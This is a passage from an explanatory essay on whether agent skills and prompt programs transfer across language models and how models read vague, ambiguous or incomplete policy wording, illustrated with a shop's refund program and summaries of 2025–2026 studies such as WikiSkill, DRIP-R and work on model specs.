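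One version of the skill was reworded without changing its meaning, another changed only the name, and a third kept the name but replaced the procedure. A misleading version allowed the model to apply rules backwards, so that from "every A is a B" it could wrongly conclude that something is an A because it is a B. Each problem included a rule that would produce the wrong answer if reversed. The table shows five of the 12 models, with each model's accuracy without a skill and the change in percentage points that each version produced.

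| Model | No skill (%) | Original | Reworded | Renamed | Different procedure | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29 | +52 | +56 | +50 | −1 | +50 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 39 | +49 | +47 | +43 | +7 | +46 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57 | +17 | +14 | +16 | +1 | +15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48 | −5 | −3 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −19 |

The procedure clearly mattered for the three models that gained most. They kept most of the benefit when the researchers changed the wording or the name, but lost nearly all of it when the researchers replaced the procedure. This is mildly reassuring for a team that wants to tidy up its program without changing its meaning.

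The original skill's effect ranged from a gain of 52 points to a loss of 5, although with 300 problems the loss could easily be chance. GPT-5-mini couldn't improve because it already solved every problem. Room to improve didn't guarantee a gain, since Qwen2.5-7B got fewer than half the problems right and gained nothing.

The misleading version clearly harmed only GPT-5-mini, which had been perfect without any skill. The other models may have ignored the permission to reverse rules, or never had a chance to use it. GPT-5-mini seems to have acted on it, at least sometimes. A test with a correct program would never reveal this difference between models. If the shop's five lines contained a mistake, one model might follow it while another did the sensible thing anyway.

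Hu and colleagues repeated the test on 283 competition maths problems with six models. The skill for these problems gave general advice on breaking down a problem and checking the answer, and no version changed any model's accuracy by more than 5 points. Accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many answers change, because a skill may correct some answers and spoil a similar number of others.

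Asking a model whether it used the program doesn't show whether the program affected its answer. Across 3,600 runs on the logic problems, the models claimed 95% of the time that they had used the program. Removing it changed the answer in about 34% of cases, and the models' claims didn't predict which ones.

### Which programs travel well

There is also good evidence that instructions written for one model can work with another. In *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2024) had a model study labelled examples and write English rules for classifying new ones, arranged as a decision tree. They then gave the rules to other models. Across three models and three tasks, the new model kept at least 90% of the original model's accuracy in 13 of 18 transfers. The researchers concluded that models could generally interpret rules written by other models.

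That conclusion is a little too favorable. Two of the tasks involved using written descriptions to tell apart two similar kinds of bird, so guessing would score about 50%. Gemini scored only 52% on one of them with GPT-3.5's rules. The remaining task used symbols and had four possible labels. GPT-4 scored 99.5% on it with its own rules, but with the same rules GPT-3.5 scored 74.5% and Gemini only 57.7%. Rules about symbols contain few vague words like "recent", so the lower scores probably came from the weaker models' trouble carrying out the rules. With GPT-3.5's rules, GPT-4 scored 87.5%, close to GPT-3.5's own 89.8%.

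Transfers between much newer models can work very well. *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026) reports tests of skills for controlling robots. In a simulator, Kimi K3 succeeded on its first attempt 12% of the time without skills and 42–66% of the time with skills from four other agents. On a real robot, skills from GPT-6 Astra raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 13% to 70%, over six easy tasks with five trials each.

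The most informative comparison is *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026), which had models develop skills through repeated practice and then exchanged the skills between five models. It put each skill's full text in the system prompt, so no model could fail to open it. Maths skills worked with almost every model. A skill developed by the small model Qwen-3.5-4B raised the much larger Gemma-4-31B's score from 33.9% to 73.1%, compared with 56.7% when Gemma used its own skill.

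Spreadsheet skills were far less portable. The small Qwen model's skill cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 50.5% to 18.1%, whereas a skill from the larger Qwen-3.6-27B raised it to 63.4%. The small model's skill included workarounds, such as writing Python in single-line commands, that helped that model avoid failures when running code. These workarounds held back Gemini, which could have written one complete script. The skill also split spreadsheet checking into many small steps, and Gemini sometimes ran out of allowed actions before finishing.

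Tang and colleagues conclude that general procedures transfer well between models, but workarounds for one model's weaknesses don't. A person writing a program could add such workarounds too. If the shop's first model kept refunding twice, the owner might add an instruction to look up the order again after every action. That would be sensible for the first model, but it might only make a better model slower and cause it to run out of steps. Some evidence suggests that using several models from the start helps avoid this. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), skills built from several models' records gave 73.1% accuracy, while those built from a single model's records gave between 36.0% and 59.4%.

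A general procedure is useful only to a model that can carry it out. In Tang and colleagues' tests with long documents, Qwen-3.5-4B wrote a search procedure that lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised Qwen-3.6-27B's from 42.1% to 52.9%. The smaller model tended to lose track of the steps and go back to its usual way of reading. *Program-Aided Patchable Skill Evolution* (2026) similarly reports that Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.6-27B both gained more from Gemma4-31B's skills than Gemma did.

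This fits with how skills seem to work. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared records of agents working with and without skills. In 65.7% of the skill cases, the skill mainly kept the agent to a more reliable sequence of steps and checks, while in only 4.5% it mainly supplied missing facts. Almost any model can use a fact it is given, such as the shop's 30-day limit, but a long procedure helps only if the model can follow it.

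Huang, Xu and colleagues rewrote the same skills as a numbered list, a bulleted list, a checklist and ordinary prose, and found no significant difference for any of the six models. The content of a skill was a better clue to how well it would work. The better skills tended to name a specific way of failing, give a concrete remedy and list risky actions to avoid. GPT-5.4 was no better than chance at picking the more useful of two skills by reading them, and when the real difference was large, it usually picked the wrong one. When the researchers told it to look for these features, its accuracy rose from 46% to 74%.

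Shorter programs also seem to do better. In SkillsBench, tasks with compact or standard-length skills gained 19.0 and 21.5 points, while those with the most comprehensive documentation gained only 0.7. The longest skills may have been used for harder tasks, so this doesn't prove that shortening a skill would improve it.

Reports of successful transfer can make it look better than it is. In *SkillAdam* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini ran skills developed with GPT-5.5 and kept about 76% or 81% of GPT-5.5's score, depending on how the skills had been developed. But GPT-5.4-mini would have earned part of that score without any skill. In *SKILL.PNG* (2026), a text skill tuned for one small model produced significant gains in three others on only one benchmark, a set of search questions. Predicting whether a skill will be safe and useful on another agent is an open problem, according to the survey *Dynamic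 Agent Skills* (2026). For now, the shop would have to test its program on the new model.

### Do the strongest models agree more?

Better models are probably less likely to be harmed by a program, as the figures of 7% and 25% in Chen and colleagues' tests suggest. A good program can also help every model without bringing them all to the same level. When Tang and colleagues gave all five models the maths skill from Qwen-3.6-27B, every score rose sharply, but the gap between the best and worst models widened. Scores ranged from 28% to 34% without a skill and from 59% to 74% with it. *Work2Skill* (2026) likewise found that skills written by either GPT-5.5 or the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B helped both models with computer tasks, but Qwen remained far behind whichever model had written the skills.

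The broadest comparison of newer models is *SkillsBench* (2026), a set of results from the testing company Vals AI, updated on November 19. It has 36 entries, all but one using OpenHands. With skills, the scores run from 18.1% for Mercury 2.5 to 69.8% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The top ten entries are within 10.6 points of each other and the next ten are within 7.4, so there is no sign that scores bunch together at the very top. A group of weaker models at the bottom accounts for much of the 52-point range.

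Some of the differences near the top are also too small to be good evidence that one model is better than another. If two runs of the same model on the same task ended differently 20% of the time, then with 87 tasks and three runs of each, chance alone would typically shift the gap between two models by about 2.8 points. Fourth and tenth place are only 3.4 points apart.

Repeating the whole test can change the gap between models even more. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 13.2 points on OpenHands with skills, but the lead is 3.0 points in Vals AI's results. The harness settings or versions may have differed. The benchmark has also changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that only 79 of the 86 tasks in an earlier set were among the 87 in version 1.1.

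Larger gaps appear between successive versions of the same model. Grok 4.5 scored 66.0%, while the newer Grok 4.6 scored only 55.8%. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 65.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 58.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.1%, below the 60.5% of Luna, a weaker model in the same family. These are overall scores with skills, so they don't show whether the skills helped the newer models less or whether those models were already worse at the tasks without them. Either way, the shop can't assume that its program will work better on a newer model, even one from the same company.

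Two models with similar scores can behave differently. If each passes 60% of tasks, there could be as many as 80% of tasks that one passes and the other fails. A leaderboard of total scores doesn't show how often they disagree.

The strongest current models have had less testing of this kind. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, plan to run 11 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, in each of four harnesses, with and without skills. They point out that most existing studies test either each model in its own company's harness or all the models in one harness, which makes it hard to separate the model's effect from the harness's. By November 2026 they had published the design but no results, and they had only four tasks, all from materials science and biology.

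## How far do models differ in what they take the words to mean?

Models treat the same customer differently partly because they interpret the program's words differently. Wording is ambiguous if competent readers can apply it to the same case in different ways. The refund program's five lines contain several kinds of ambiguity.

"Recent" in step 2 is vague. Every reader would count an order that came yesterday as recent and none would count one from two years ago, but there is no sharp line in between. "Damaged" is vague too, since readers could disagree about whether a faint scratch under the lamp's base counts.

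"Store credit" in step 3 can mean a balance to spend in the shop or permission to buy now and pay later. Hardly anyone would choose the second meaning here, because context usually shows which meaning is intended.

Step 2 ends with "refund it", and "it" could refer to the item or the order. The customer with the cracked lamp would get back $95 for the item or $107 for the order, which includes shipping. If she had also bought a $300 table in the same order, the refund would be $95 or $407.

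"Otherwise" in step 3 is also ambiguous. It could cover everyone who fails either condition in step 2, or only people whose damaged item isn't recent. Suppose a customer's lamp arrived yesterday in perfect condition, but she has changed her mind. She gets store credit under the first reading and nothing under the second.

The five lines are plain commands, but many authors would write step 4 as "You should get a manager's approval". "Should" can mean that a step is required or that it is only recommended, while "must" normally means that it is required.

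An instruction that is missing altogether, such as what to do when step 1 finds no order, is a separate problem.

### Vague words

In a case about whether a landscaper's insurance covered an in-ground trampoline, the US federal judge Kevin Newsom asked language models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are suited to such questions. They wrote 138 insurance disputes that each depended on the meaning of a contested term, gave them to 15 models, and compared the answers with those of about 30 people per dispute.

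In 84 of the 138 disputes, most people thought the insurance covered the loss. GPT-4 answered that it did in 77, not all of them among those 84, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 59. The small Gemma 7B found coverage in 131 disputes and the 8-billion-parameter Llama in none. Results this extreme probably reflect a weak model's tendency to repeat one answer rather than its understanding of words like "landscaping".

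The researchers also asked each question in nine ways, such as "is John covered" and "do you agree that John is covered". Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict for all nine wordings. Some of the wordings were double negatives that would confuse people too, but even when one wording was allowed to differ, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in only 68 disputes. Some of the apparent difference in how models understand a term may therefore come from the wording of the question.

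An agent often has to turn a vague word into a number. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku 4.5 that architects should spend more time on innovation, used one of ten words such as "slightly" or "drastically" to say how much more, and recorded the share of time the model chose. The ten words produced only five typical values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50%, while "moderately" led to 45% and "drastically" to 70%.

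When the model also knew the current share, that number usually mattered more than the word. Strong words led to a share about 40 points higher than weak ones when the current share was almost zero, but all ten words led to 80% when it was 75%. Tabach tested only one model, so the experiment can't show how models differ. But it suggests that a model's reading of "recent" could shift with other numbers in the text, such as a 14-day limit in an unrelated rule.

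Models also differ from people in how widely they apply vague words. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compared the proportions that people and models describe as "many". The middle half of people's uses covered 30 percentage points, compared with 20 for the ordinary models. The two reasoning models, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, tended to apply vague words over either a much wider or a much narrower range than people did.

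### Pronouns and double meanings

A careful employee who noticed that "refund it" was ambiguous would ask the owner, but models seem less likely to notice. In *Correct-Detect* (2025), people and models read sentences with two nouns and a "he" or "she", and could answer that the pronoun was ambiguous. People gave that answer much more often when the pronoun was ambiguous than when it wasn't, while the models gave it about equally often in both cases. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes models as often choosing one reading without mentioning any other.

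Training may contribute to these differences. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) had models translate ambiguous Chinese sentences 50 times each. Models that had learned only from large collections of text tended to produce both meanings. Further training to follow instructions tended to make them settle on one. That makes a model more consistent from run to run, but two models can settle on different meanings.

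Company policies contain the same kinds of wording. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines the policies in τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. One airline rule applies if a customer has already flown part of "the flight", which could mean the whole reservation or only the leg she wants to change. Mistral Large 3 refused to change or cancel the remaining flights in one run but offered to cancel the return leg in another.

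Another rule lets the agent compensate a customer for a delay "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". If "after" sets a condition, a customer who keeps her booking gets nothing, but if the rule only describes the usual order of events, she can still be eligible. The benchmark's official answers follow the second reading. Across two tasks that depended on this rule, GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral mostly agreed with each other, but they matched the official answer in only one of 24 runs.

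### "Should" and "must"

Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, asked models whether sentences about everyday situations expressed an obligation. Adding a word such as "must" raised the share of yes answers from 2% to 98% for GPT-4o and from 0% to 54% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. The added words had less effect on people than on GPT-4o. On a scale from 0 to 5, they raised people's average rating from 1.9 to 3.3 and GPT-4o's from 0.1 to 4.9.

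The presence of a word like "must" or "should" made more difference than which word it was. On average, the models gave a verdict of obligation 86% of the time for "must", 83% for "ought", 79% for "should" and 64% for "have to". So a model may treat "should" as an order when the author meant it as advice.

But a model can recognise an obligation without obeying it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested whether agents followed rules written with eight verbs of different strength, from "must" through "should" to "recommend". GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 complied nearly every time, whichever verb the rule contained. Grok and DeepSeek complied far less often when the verb was weaker than a direct command. If the shop wrote step 4 with "should", some models would get the manager's approval and others often wouldn't. This is one of the clearest differences between models in these experiments,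 and one of the easiest to avoid, by writing the rule as a direct command.

*The Deontic Gap* (2026) reports that AI-written text uses "should" and "have to" less often than people's writing does, but "must" at least as often. So a model that drafts a program could turn the program author's advice into requirements.

### A real returns policy

The experiment closest to the refund program is *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for ambiguous clauses in Amazon's returns policy, such as a requirement that items be in "unused condition", which leaves unclear whether a customer can return a lamp after plugging it in once. They built 40 return requests from these clauses and combined each with ten simulated customers. An agent could reach any of seven outcomes, including a full refund, a gift card, a replacement and a refusal.

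GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-35B all reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of the 400 cases, and each reached a different outcome in 13.3%. Each model also ran three times on a sample of the cases. Two runs of GPT-4.1, the most consistent of the four, agreed 69.5% of the time, while two runs of GPT-OSS-120B, the least consistent, agreed only 28.6% of the time.

Borkakoty and colleagues conclude that each model interprets the policy in its own way. That may be right, but comparing 4.2% with 28.6–69.5% overstates the evidence, because four runs agree less often than two even if they all come from one model. Suppose a model chooses one outcome 70% of the time and three others 10% each. Two of its runs would agree 52% of the time, but four would agree 24%. The reported figures show that an ambiguous policy leads to very unstable outcomes, but not how much of the instability comes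 from the choice of model.

People also found the cases hard. Two annotators who listed the plausible outcomes for ten of the requests disagreed substantially. Under the same policy, all four models refused fewer requests when told to be very helpful than when told to be direct.

Cao likewise found more variation where a policy was ambiguous. On the seven airline tasks that depended on an ambiguous clause, two runs of the same model ended differently about 29% of the time, compared with 18% on the other 43 tasks. Some of that gap arises because Cao counted a task as affected by ambiguity only if at least one run had failed, which kept tasks that every model always passed out of the group of seven.

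### Five judges and 56 rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured differences between models more directly. The researchers took 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution, a list of principles that the company has used to train Claude, and reworded them as requirements for a single response, such as "Your response must not be threatening or aggressive." They then asked five models (two Qwen models, two Gemma models and Llama 3.3 70B) whether each response in a set of conversations complied with each rule. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT.

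Each judge always gave its most probable answer, so chance should account for very little of their disagreement. The judges also evaluated the same finished text, which removes the differences that build up when agents take different actions. The remaining disagreement comes mostly from how the models applied the rule, although some of it could be plain mistakes.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the 1,000 conversations tested. The judges disagreed most often on a rule requiring a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and fair treatment (94% of conversations), followed by one requiring a response to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit (86%). They disagreed in only 21% of conversations on a rule about respecting freedom of thought, expression and religion.

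The two worst rules are odd to apply to an ordinary conversation. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet, a helpful reply won't mention equality. One judge may conclude that the reply breaks the rule, and another that the rule doesn't apply. A rule's author could remove much of this disagreement about scope by stating when the rule applies.

A dissent from any one of five judges is also a sensitive test. If each judge independently departed from a shared reading 10% of the time, the panel would fail to agree in 41% of cases. He and colleagues therefore also used entropy, which distinguishes a lone dissenter from an even split. If a share p of the judges answers yes, the entropy in bits is

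H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For five judges there are only three possible values.

| Split | Calculation | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | everyone agrees | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32 | 0.97 |

The rule about equality had an average entropy of 0.81. Since the judges disagreed in 94% of cases, this average implies that they split 3–2 in about half of all cases and 4–1 in about 40%. A single unusual judge can't explain the 3–2 splits. But entropy doesn't show which judges disagree or whether the majority's reading is better.

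### Broad and narrow readings

A reader can apply a rule strictly as written or according to its purpose. Step 3 withholds store credit if the customer "has complained before". Strictly as written, this covers any earlier complaint, including the letter about a late delivery. But if its purpose is to stop people who make a habit of claiming, one letter about a different problem doesn't count.

To find out whether models favor a rule's wording or its purpose, He and colleagues asked each judge for a verdict three times: with no guidance, with an instruction to follow the ordinary meaning of the words and ignore any further purpose, and with an instruction to serve the rule's purpose. They kept the cases in which the two instructions led a judge to opposite verdicts, and checked which of those verdicts matched the one it gave without guidance.

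All five judges leaned towards broad readings on average, but to different degrees. How broadly they read also depended on the rule. Broad readings dominated for a rule about minimizing existential risks to humanity, while most judges read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly. So the shop couldn't predict how a model would read every line by labelling it "literal" or "flexible".

### Telling every model how to interpret

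For their first remedy, the researchers wrote 12 instructions based on the standard principles courts use to interpret laws. They gave each instruction to all five judges without changing the rules. They tested the five rules with the highest entropy on 5,000 conversations.

| Rule | No instruction | Narrow | Broad | Lowest of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
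| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Minimize unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Most instructions reduced disagreement, but no single one was best for every rule. The most effective instruction for the rule about equality was to treat anything a rule doesn't list as deliberately left out. For the rule about caution, it was to read the parts of a rule as compatible with each other. The instruction to read rules broadly reduced disagreement on four of the rules but slightly increased it on the rule about human control.

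An average entropy of 0.55 means that the judges still disagreed in at least 57% of cases, since even a 3–2 split contributes only 0.97. The instructions could also create disagreement where there had been none. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one of the 12 reduced average entropy in disputed cases by more than it raised average entropy in cases where the judges had agreed. The overall average still fell with all 12, because the judges had initially agreed in so few cases.

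A shop could try this by adding one line, such as "Read these rules according to their purpose." It would need to test the effect on each of its steps. The line would do little to clarify "refund it", since the purpose of a refund doesn't settle whether shipping is included.

### Rewriting the rule

The second remedy is to reword the rule. A small Qwen model proposed new versions, and a larger Qwen model judged conversations under each version, following each of the 12 interpretive instructions in turn. He and colleagues treated the instructions as 12 different readers and looked for the wording that produced the most agreement among them. In one method, they prompted the small model with difficult cases and kept its best suggestion. In another, they trained the small model, rewarding wording that produced agreement and stayed close to the original.

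They tried this on five rules, none of them among the rules that had most divided the panel of five judges. On 5,000 new conversations, the best revisions cut entropy from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. This result isn't comparable with the far smaller improvement from the interpretive instructions. All 12 readers were the same model under different instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that different models would agree on the new wording.

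Readers may agree more about the revised rules because those rules require less. One rule originally required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revised rule requires only that it "not promote or condone" them. Almost any reply about a spreadsheet satisfies the revised rule, but readers can disagree about whether it satisfies the original. The revisions also changed the rules on privacy and freedom of expression from duties to prohibitions.

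Seven people judged whether each revision had substantially changed the rule's meaning. A majority thought it hadn't for each of the best revisions, but for only one of the five rules when the revisions came from prompting alone. In the worst case, a rule about minimizing long-term risks to humanity became a demand for an "original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme", which readers can apply consistently but which no longer has the original meaning.

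The shop has an advantage over this procedure because its owner can decide what the words mean. Writing the owner's decisions about the 30 days and the shipping into step 2 removes two of that step's ambiguities without a search for wording that models happen to agree on.

### Testing a longer specification

Rules in a long document can be clear separately but conflict when applied together. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in the documents that AI companies write to describe how their models should behave.

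The researchers began with a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three models wrote requests in which an answer would have to trade one value against the other, plus versions in which the user clearly favored one side. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will cut costs by half, with no caveats. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests.

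Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered them. For each request, Claude Opus 4 described a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favoring it, and placed each model's answer on it. The disagreement score was the standard deviation of the 12 scores for whichever of the two values divided the models more. Of about 300,000 varied requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

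This alone doesn't show that the models read a document differently, since the companies train their models on different principles. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at five OpenAI models, which share the company's published Model Spec. Three other models judged by majority vote whether each answer complied with the spec.

| Requests | At least one of the five fails (%) | All five fail (%) |
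|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9 | 1.1 |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1 | 5.1 |

The rise in the middle column is partly automatic, because five very different answers are more likely to include a bad one. The last column is better evidence of a problem in the document. Varied answers should make it more likely that at least one complies, yet failure by all five was 4.6 times as common. The share of requests on which all five failed rose from 0.7% in the group where OpenAI's models disagreed least to 9.7% in the group where they disagreed most. Some of these cases involved direct conflicts, such as between a principle of assuming good intentions and a restriction on risky information.

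Disagreement between models can therefore help an author find lines that need work. It is far from a precise sign of a problem, since at least one model complied in 90% of even the most disputed cases. The requests were designed to cause conflict, so these rates don't apply to everyday use.

The three judges allow a more direct comparison of how models read the same document. Across 5,000 answers, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged a problem in 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and o3 in 35.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of answers, Claude and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%. If the judges had flagged answers at random at these rates, pairs would have agreed about 52% of the time. They actually agreed 72% of the time on average, which is 42% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The researchers report this as a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, a standard measure of agreement.

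Most of the disagreements the researchers checked came from different interpretations rather than oversights. In one, a user asked how a bank assesses loan risk, and a model gave a simplified example. Claude accepted the example as educational, but o3 considered it financial advice without the necessary disclaimer. No judge was consistently the strictest, so the shop couldn't correct for a judge's interpretation by raising or lowering its standard.

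### Is vagueness sometimes useful?

Removing every vague word would have drawbacks. Under a 30-day limit, a customer who opened her parcel on day 31 because she had been in hospital would not get a refund. If the rule says "recent" instead, an employee can use judgment, and can treat a bunch of flowers differently from a sofa. He et al. note that lawmakers, too, sometimes choose broad wording so that a law can adapt to circumstances they can't foresee, and so that people who want different things can agree on a text.

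But legal systems have ways to control the discretion that vague wording creates. Courts follow earlier decisions, higher courts correct lower ones, and agencies issue detailed regulations. Businesses have supervisors, audits and procedures for escalating hard cases. A model that runs the refund program has none of these unless the shop provides them. It has no record of how it treated earlier customers unless the harness includes one in the model's input.

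A model given discretion can also favor customers for the wrong reasons. In the returns experiment by Borkakoty and colleagues, simulated customers with more extraverted or neurotic personalities got slightly more of what they wanted relative to the company's interests, and agreeable ones got slightly less. The correlations were small, about 0.1 or below, but a shop probably wouldn't want to favor customers who make more fuss.

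The argument for useful vagueness applies to only some of the program's ambiguities. "Damaged" could reasonably be left open, because no list could cover every kind of damage. But nobody benefits from uncertainty about what "it" refers to or whether "should" is an order. For "recent", the shop could set a 30-day limit and have the agent pass later claims to a manager, who could still make exceptions.

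### Do stronger models converge on one reading?

There is some evidence that models differ in how closely their readings match people's. In the insurance disputes, Purushothama and colleagues measured how well each model's probabilities matched the share of people who thought the policy applied. With the most favorable wording for each model, GPT-4's probabilities explained 60% of the variation in people's verdicts and Llama 3.3 70B's explained 52%. No smaller model's explained more than 27%. Models that are closer to the ordinary human reading should also be closer to each other. But these models are old, and the weak ones had the most room to improve.

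Results from newer models are less encouraging. GPT-5 was the strongest of the three models that Cao examined, but its success rate fell from 64.5% on airline tasks without an ambiguous clause to 32.1% on the seven with one. Kimi and Mistral lost only about 5 percentage points each and did better than GPT-5 on those seven. In one task, a customer wanted to change to flights to a different New York airport. The official answer was to change the booking, but in three of its four runs GPT-5 declined to do so and made a separate reservation. Seven tasks are too few to show that stronger models generally lose more accuracy on ambiguous tasks, but they do show that a model can be better at clear tasks without being better at guessing what an author meant.

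In the returns experiment, GPT-4.1 agreed with itself most often, ahead of the newer GPT-5. The three judges of OpenAI's Model Spec were among the leading models of 2025, but their agreement was less than halfway from chance to full agreement. None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may agree more.

Greater ability should help when the context contains clues to the right reading. A strong model is more likely to infer that a shop wouldn't refund a $300 table because a lamp in the same order was cracked. But nothing in the five lines favors 30 days over 14 as the meaning of "recent", so a stronger model has no more evidence than a weaker one. If two strong models choose the same number, it will be because they share a habit or a convention.

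## What happens where the program says nothing?

Step 3 of the refund program withholds store credit from customers who have complained before, but none of the five lines gives an alternative. An employee could send such a customer away, offer a replacement lamp or ask a manager, and all three would fit the text. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as the omission of an essential requirement, which leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviors possible. Ambiguity comes instead from words that are present. The owner could clarify "complained" by excluding letters about late deliveries, and fewer customers would be affected, but the employee would still have no instruction for the rest. The two problems can overlap, since "recent" is both a vague word and a missing number.

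When a model reaches a gap in the program, it still has to do something, even if it only asks a question. If the instructions don't favor any option, its choice depends mostly on tendencies learned in training. Companies train their models on different data and with different methods, and change both between versions, so two models, or two versions of one model, can handle the same gap differently.

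Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details such as dates, places and technical terms from research questions given to three agents that search the web and write reports. They then traced where the words in the agents' searches came from. When the questions were incomplete, fewer words came from the question and more came from no visible source, which the researchers attribute to knowledge from training. The reports met the original need less well, but their citations supported their claims about as often as before. A report can therefore be accurate and well sourced but answer a different question from the one the person had in mind.

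### Sixty requirements, half of them left out

Yang and colleagues measured how often models do what an author wants but hasn't written down. The three tasks were giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. For each, they collected 20 plausible requirements from published prompts, GPT-4o's suggestions and mistakes in models' answers, and people helped select the important ones. The travel requirements included mentioning visa rules and warning about bad weather.

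Each prompt stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements. The researchers rotated the selection so that each requirement was stated in half of the prompts and could be compared with the half that left it out. A Python script or a language model then checked each answer against all 20 requirements. A person reviewed 1,095 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them.

On average, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt didn't state it. The largest drop was 93.1 points. But in 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of its answers.

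| Unstated requirements | Met almost always (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1 |
| About format | 70.7 |
| About content | 39.9 |
| About style | 32.0 |
| Applying to every answer | 53.2 |
| Applying only under some condition | 22.9 |
| Taken from published prompts | 65.2 |

Models probably do well on format requirements, such as beginning with a summary, because companies train them to write that way for everyone. Only five of the 60 requirements were about format, though, so the 70.7% is a rough figure. The result for conditional requirements is firmer because there were 24 of them, but it may be too high, since the checker counted a requirement as met when its condition didn't apply to the answer.

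The shop's gap is conditional because it matters only for customers with an earlier complaint. Prompt writers seem to be bad at spotting such gaps. Only 14% of the requirements in published prompts were conditional, and the models would have met most of the published requirements without being told. They wrote down what the model already did and left out the special cases where it needed instructions.

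The rest of the prompt also affects how a model fills a gap. Success on an unstated requirement varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice that for stated requirements. If the shop rewrote step 5, it could change how the model treats customers whom step 3 doesn't cover.

Gaps are hard to find by reading a few answers. Suppose a gap matters in a share r of cases, the model handles a share v of those badly, and the author notices a share n of the bad ones. Each answer the author reads then reveals the gap with probability rvn, and a 95% chance of finding it requires

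N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − rvn)

answers. In Yang and colleagues' example, a gap that matters in 20% of cases, goes wrong half the time and is always noticeable takes 29 answers to find. If only 5% of the shop's customers fell into the gap at step 3, the owner would need to read 119.

### When the model changes

Yang and colleagues tested how updates affect these defaults by running the same prompts on three 2024 versions of GPT-4o and three versions of Llama 70B. Most results stayed about the same or improved with a newer version, but 22.9% got worse. Compliance fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. In two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, the rates were 4.3% for unstated requirements and 2.3% for stated ones.

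One requirement for the product descriptions was that customers could skim the key information. When the prompt didn't mention this requirement, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to meet it than the May version. A shop whose product pages had been easy to skim might never have thought to make this a requirement, so it would have had no test to catch the change.

Those models are old, but newer models have also scored lower than their predecessors. Grok 4.6 did worse than Grok 4.5 on SkillsBench, and GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on *ContractBench* (2026), which measures how often agents complete a task without violating what it calls an observation contract. GPT-5 passed 70.7% of 99 runs, GPT-5.1 passed 48.5%, and GPT-5.2 passed 74.8%. These are total scores too, so they don't show whether the defaults changed.

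Switching to another company's model could expose more gaps in a prompt. A prompt developed by trial and error corrects the first model's mistakes, as the workarounds in some skills do, but omits instructions for whatever that model did correctly by default. A second model may need some of those instructions.

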